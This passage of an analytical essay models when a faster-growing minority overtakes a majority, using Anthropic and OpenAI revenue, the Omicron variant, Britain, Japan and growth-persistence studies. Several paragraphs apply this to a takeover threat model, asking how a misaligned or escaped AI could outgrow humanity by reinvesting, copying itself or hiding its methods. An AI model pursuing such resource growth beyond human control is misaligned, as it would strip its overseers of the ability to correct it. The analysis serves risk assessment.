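The date of the crossing also depends on accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of its cloud sales and OpenAI counts only its share. By our calculation, Anthropic's lead in early April disappears if OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 20% or more. By the end of July, when Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, the reduction would have to be 38%. If the true reduction is 25%, the crossing happened about a month later, in early May, because Anthropic's faster growth soon outweighed the fixed accounting difference.

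Run rates also favour the faster-growing company. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison. OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue over the past twelve months is 39% of the current run rate for a company that grows 10-fold a year, and 58% for one that grows 3.4-fold. At those growth rates, the faster-growing company catches up in revenue over the past year more than four months after it catches up in run rate.

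The figures are sometimes revised. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so the earlier figure made the two companies nearly equal six months after Anthropic had supposedly overtaken OpenAI. The revised figure made Anthropic 42% larger.

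### An edge that came and went

TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to about $81 billion. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. We used these and the earlier figures to calculate how the edge changed over time, taking the ratio in January 2024 as 15.

| Period | Anthropic's growth in the period | OpenAI's growth in the period | Growth edge, per year |
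|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.5-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 9-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.9 |
| January to early April 2026 | 3.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 4.1 |
| April to July 2026 | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| August and September 2026 | 1.1-fold | 1.25-fold | −0.8 |
| October 2026 | 1.1-fold | none | 1.6 |

The rows for 2026 cover short periods with imprecise dates, so their yearly rates are rough. Quarterly revenue is a steadier measure, and it also shows Anthropic's growth advantage over OpenAI disappearing in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

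Yet the average edge from January 2024 to October 2026 was 1.1, very close to the 1.08 in Epoch AI's fits. A constant edge fits this race well over nearly three years, but not over any three-month period, which matters for short deadlines. A forecaster who extrapolated the edge from early 2026 would have expected Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI to grow 58-fold in a year, while one who used the edge from August and September would have expected OpenAI to retake the lead within about six months.

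You and Bye suggest that the burst in early 2026 may have come because coding agents became good enough, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, for many more people to pay for them. Something similar happened to OpenAI, which earned $28 million in 2022, reached $1 billion a year in 2023 after it launched ChatGPT, and then slowed to tripling in 2024. If growth comes in such steps, the edge depends on who reaches the next step first, and past growth is weak evidence of who that will be.

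Fast growth was also expensive. Anthropic had to buy much of its extra computing power under short-term contracts, which its stock-market filing describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year deals. This was the main reason its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue growth by $600 million. To secure cheaper capacity, Anthropic has made purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. A misaligned AI that tried to grow this fast would also need suppliers willing to expand for it.

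The race is an imperfect test in two other ways. Anthropic started much closer to its rival than a 1% holder is to the majority. At an edge of 1.1 a year, climbing from 1% to a majority would take about four years, longer than these figures cover. Anthropic also overtook only one competitor. At the end of July it earned roughly a third of the generative AI market's revenue, so everyone else combined still earned about twice as much.

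### Omicron in England

The formula is much more accurate for virus variants. In early December 2021, the UK Health Security Agency estimated that cases of the new Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 were doubling every two to three days. Cases of Delta, which then caused nearly all infections in England, were roughly flat. Omicron's growth edge was therefore between 0.23 and 0.35 a day, and the formula predicts that its share would rise from 1% to 50% in 13 to 20 days. The actual rise took about two weeks, from around 1% of English cases at the start of December to around half by the middle of the month.

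This climb started from the same share as Christiano's misaligned AI, and Omicron kept its edge throughout. One reason is that the edge came from the virus itself. Omicron could infect many people who were immune to Delta, an ability Delta could not acquire. Another reason is that two weeks was too short for anyone to develop a measure aimed at Omicron alone. When people became more cautious in December, they slowed the spread of both variants.

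A company can lose its edge when a rival releases a better product. A misaligned AI's edge would resemble Omicron's only if the majority could neither copy the source of that edge nor respond in time. The majority is less likely to respond in time if the AI grows very fast. If the AI's resources doubled relative to the majority's every week, it would go from 1% of the total to parity in less than seven weeks.

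### Britain and Japan

National economies overtake each other so slowly that the faster-growing one's advantage has plenty of time to disappear. Forethought states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70% of the world economy. Eight times the present US share of 25% would be 200%, so the comparison works only if the eightfold change applies to the ratio of the rest of the world's output to the country's own. That ratio is now 3 for the United States, and dividing it by eight gives 0.375, which corresponds to a US share of 73%.

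Britain's share of world output rose gradually. Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy* (2001) put it at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. This eightfold rise took more than three and a half centuries, with Britain's output growing on average 0.6% a year faster than the rest of the world's. The figures for 1500 and 1700 are reconstructions from thin evidence, so the early part of this rise is uncertain.

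Britain gained fastest between 1820 and 1870, when its edge was about 1.2% a year. Someone who applied the formula in 1870 would have predicted that Britain would equal the rest of the world combined in about 2066. Instead, Britain's lead ended when the rest of the world was still about 10 times its size, and its share had slipped to 8.2% by 1913 as the United States and Germany industrialised with much of the same technology.

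Japan shows the same thing from the follower's side. By Maddison's figures, its income per person rose from 20% of the American level in 1950 to 69% in 1973. That is a gain of about 5.5% a year on the United States, and at that rate the formula predicts equal incomes in 1980. But after 1973 Japan gained only about 1% a year, reaching 81% of the American level in 1990, and by 1998 it had fallen back to 75%.

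As Japan closed the gap, it had less foreign technology left to adopt, so adoption added less to its growth. A misaligned AI that grew by copying the majority's models and factories would face the same problem, but one that grew by reinvesting more of its income would not.

### How long growth edges last

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, asked whether China and India were likely to keep growing as fast as forecasters expected. Using national income data for most countries since the 1950s, they compared each country's average growth in one decade with its average growth in the next. The correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that fast growers always stay equally far ahead and 0 would mean that past growth doesn't help predict later growth.

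They also looked at episodes in which a country grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and growth afterwards typically dropped to about 2%, close to the world average. China's run of more than three decades was the longest in the data.

Their correlation implies that a country that grew faster than average in one decade would keep, on average, about 30% of that advantage in the next, if the spread of growth rates is similar in every decade. We calculate that an advantage shrinking steadily at this rate halves roughly every 5.8 years.

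The evidence for a constant edge is even weaker for companies. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) studied companies listed on American stock exchanges from the 1950s to the 1990s. They counted how many grew faster than each year's median for several years in a row. If growth were a coin toss, one company in 32, or about 3%, would beat the median five years running. Long runs of above-median profit growth were about as common as chance would predict. Above-median sales growth lasted somewhat longer.

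Chan and colleagues measured ordinary companies, and the leading AI developers have so far been exceptions. You and Bye write that a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grows by over 100% a year. They quote the research firm Exponential View, which finds that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off one or two years after they find a product that customers want. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing by more than 100% a year with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Their growth shows how unusual the AI market is, but not that either company can keep an edge over the other, since most of the growth is common to both.

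These studies also average over very different causes of fast growth. A country may grow quickly because of a commodity boom that lasts three years or a high saving rate that lasts thirty. The average half-life is a reasonable guess when the cause of an edge is unknown, but a poor one when the cause is known to be durable.

### When the edge decays

A decaying edge can run out before the smaller holder catches up. Let e be the growth edge at the start and h the number of years in which it halves. Parity comes when the yearly edges add up to ln(r), but the edges of a steadily decaying advantage never add up to more than

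e × h / ln(2), or about 1.44 × e × h.

The smaller holder reaches parity only if this total is larger than ln(r). To check this, let T be the time the holder would take to reach parity if the edge stayed constant. If T is longer than 1.44 half-lives, the holder never reaches parity.

If T is shorter, parity comes after

−h × log₂(1 − ln(2) × T / h) years.

We calculated the results for a 1% share. Where the smaller holder never reaches parity, the table gives the share at which it levels off.

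| Relative growth in the first year (S / M) | Constant edge | Halves every 10 years | Halves every 5 years | Halves every 3 years | Halves every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.3 years | 22 years | never (16%) | never (6%) | never (3%) |
| 2 | 6.6 years | 8.9 years | 18 years | never (17%) | never (7%) |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 4.9 years | 6.3 years | 14.7 years | never (19%) |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |

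(The first column gives the relative growth a holder would have over a full year if its starting edge lasted that long.)

Decay hardly affects a holder that grows fast enough to reach parity early. A holder whose starting edge would make it ten times larger relative to the majority in a year still reaches parity within three and a half years if that edge halves every two years. But a holder whose resources triple while the majority's double would reach parity in 11.3 years with a constant edge, and never reaches it if the edge halves every five years.

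The lowest starting edge that still leads to parity is ln(2) × ln(r) / h. We converted this into relative growth per year.

| Half-life of the edge | Minimum relative growth from 1% | Minimum relative growth from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 2.9-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 5 years | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 5.8 years (from the correlation for countries) | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
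| 10 years | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

A 1% holder that gains a constant 5% a year on the majority reaches parity after 94 years. If that edge halves every 5.8 years, the holder gains only about 50% on the majority in total, and its share levels off at 1.5%. With the same decay, the ordinary advantages that seemed to need centuries would never lead to an overtaking.

This conclusion depends on the edge decaying all the way to zero. Suppose the 1% holder starts at 1.5-fold relative growth and keeps a permanent edge of 0.05 a year, perhaps because it reinvests more of its income, while the rest of its edge halves every five years. It then reaches parity after about 41 years. With even a small lasting edge, the faster grower again overtakes eventually, so a majority holder whose rival is slowing down should also check what growth rate the rival settles at.

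Whether a boom helps a small, fast-growing holder overtake the majority depends on what erodes its edge in growth rate. Take a holder with a 1% share that grows at twice the majority's rate, and whose edge halves every five years. If the majority grows by 3% a year, the holder gains a total of 24% on it and stays close to a 1% share. If the majority grows 2.6-fold a year, the holder's initial edge is 32 times larger, and it catches up in eight years. But if rivals also copy its methods faster during the boom, so that the edge halves each time the majority grows by a given factor, the holder's share levels off where it would have in the slow economy. The edge seems more likely to halve on a fixed schedule where courts or regulators erode it, and to halve faster in a boom where rival AI systems do the copying.

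### The bias of studying winners

Anthropic, Omicron, Britain and Japan are all well known because they grew fast. You and Bye mention that, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every dedicated model developer, including the Chinese laboratories and Mistral, was still below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's curves start at $1 billion, so companies that never reached that level could not appear in a comparison like this one. Other coronavirus variants that caused alarm in 2021, such as Beta and Gamma, never became common in England.

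Studying only the holders that overtook their rivals can be misleading. Suppose that many holders each start with a 1% share of a different market. Each year, every holder has an equal chance of doubling or halving relative to its rivals, so none has a lasting edge. Over ten years, a holder reaches parity in 22 of the 1,024 equally likely histories, or about 2%. In all 22, it doubled in each of the first seven years or in eight of the first nine. Anyone who studied only these holders would conclude that they had a large and steady edge.

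The same mistake affects forecasts. In this example, only 7% of holders that have doubled relative to their rivals two years running reach parity within the next eight years, because their past doublings were luck. Extrapolating from those doublings would predict parity in about five years.

Real growth is less random than that, and Omicron's advantage was plainly not luck. To tell a real advantage from luck, an observer can look for a cause that would still operate next year, or make a forecast before the result is known, as Epoch AI did. Forecasts for every small holder that seems to be gaining, including those that later fail, would be an even better test.

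The bias can also work in the other direction. The countries and companies studied traded openly, published much of what they knew and faced rivals free to imitate them. An AI that could copy itself or hide its methods might keep its advantage longer than they did, but there is no sample of escaped AI systems to test this on.
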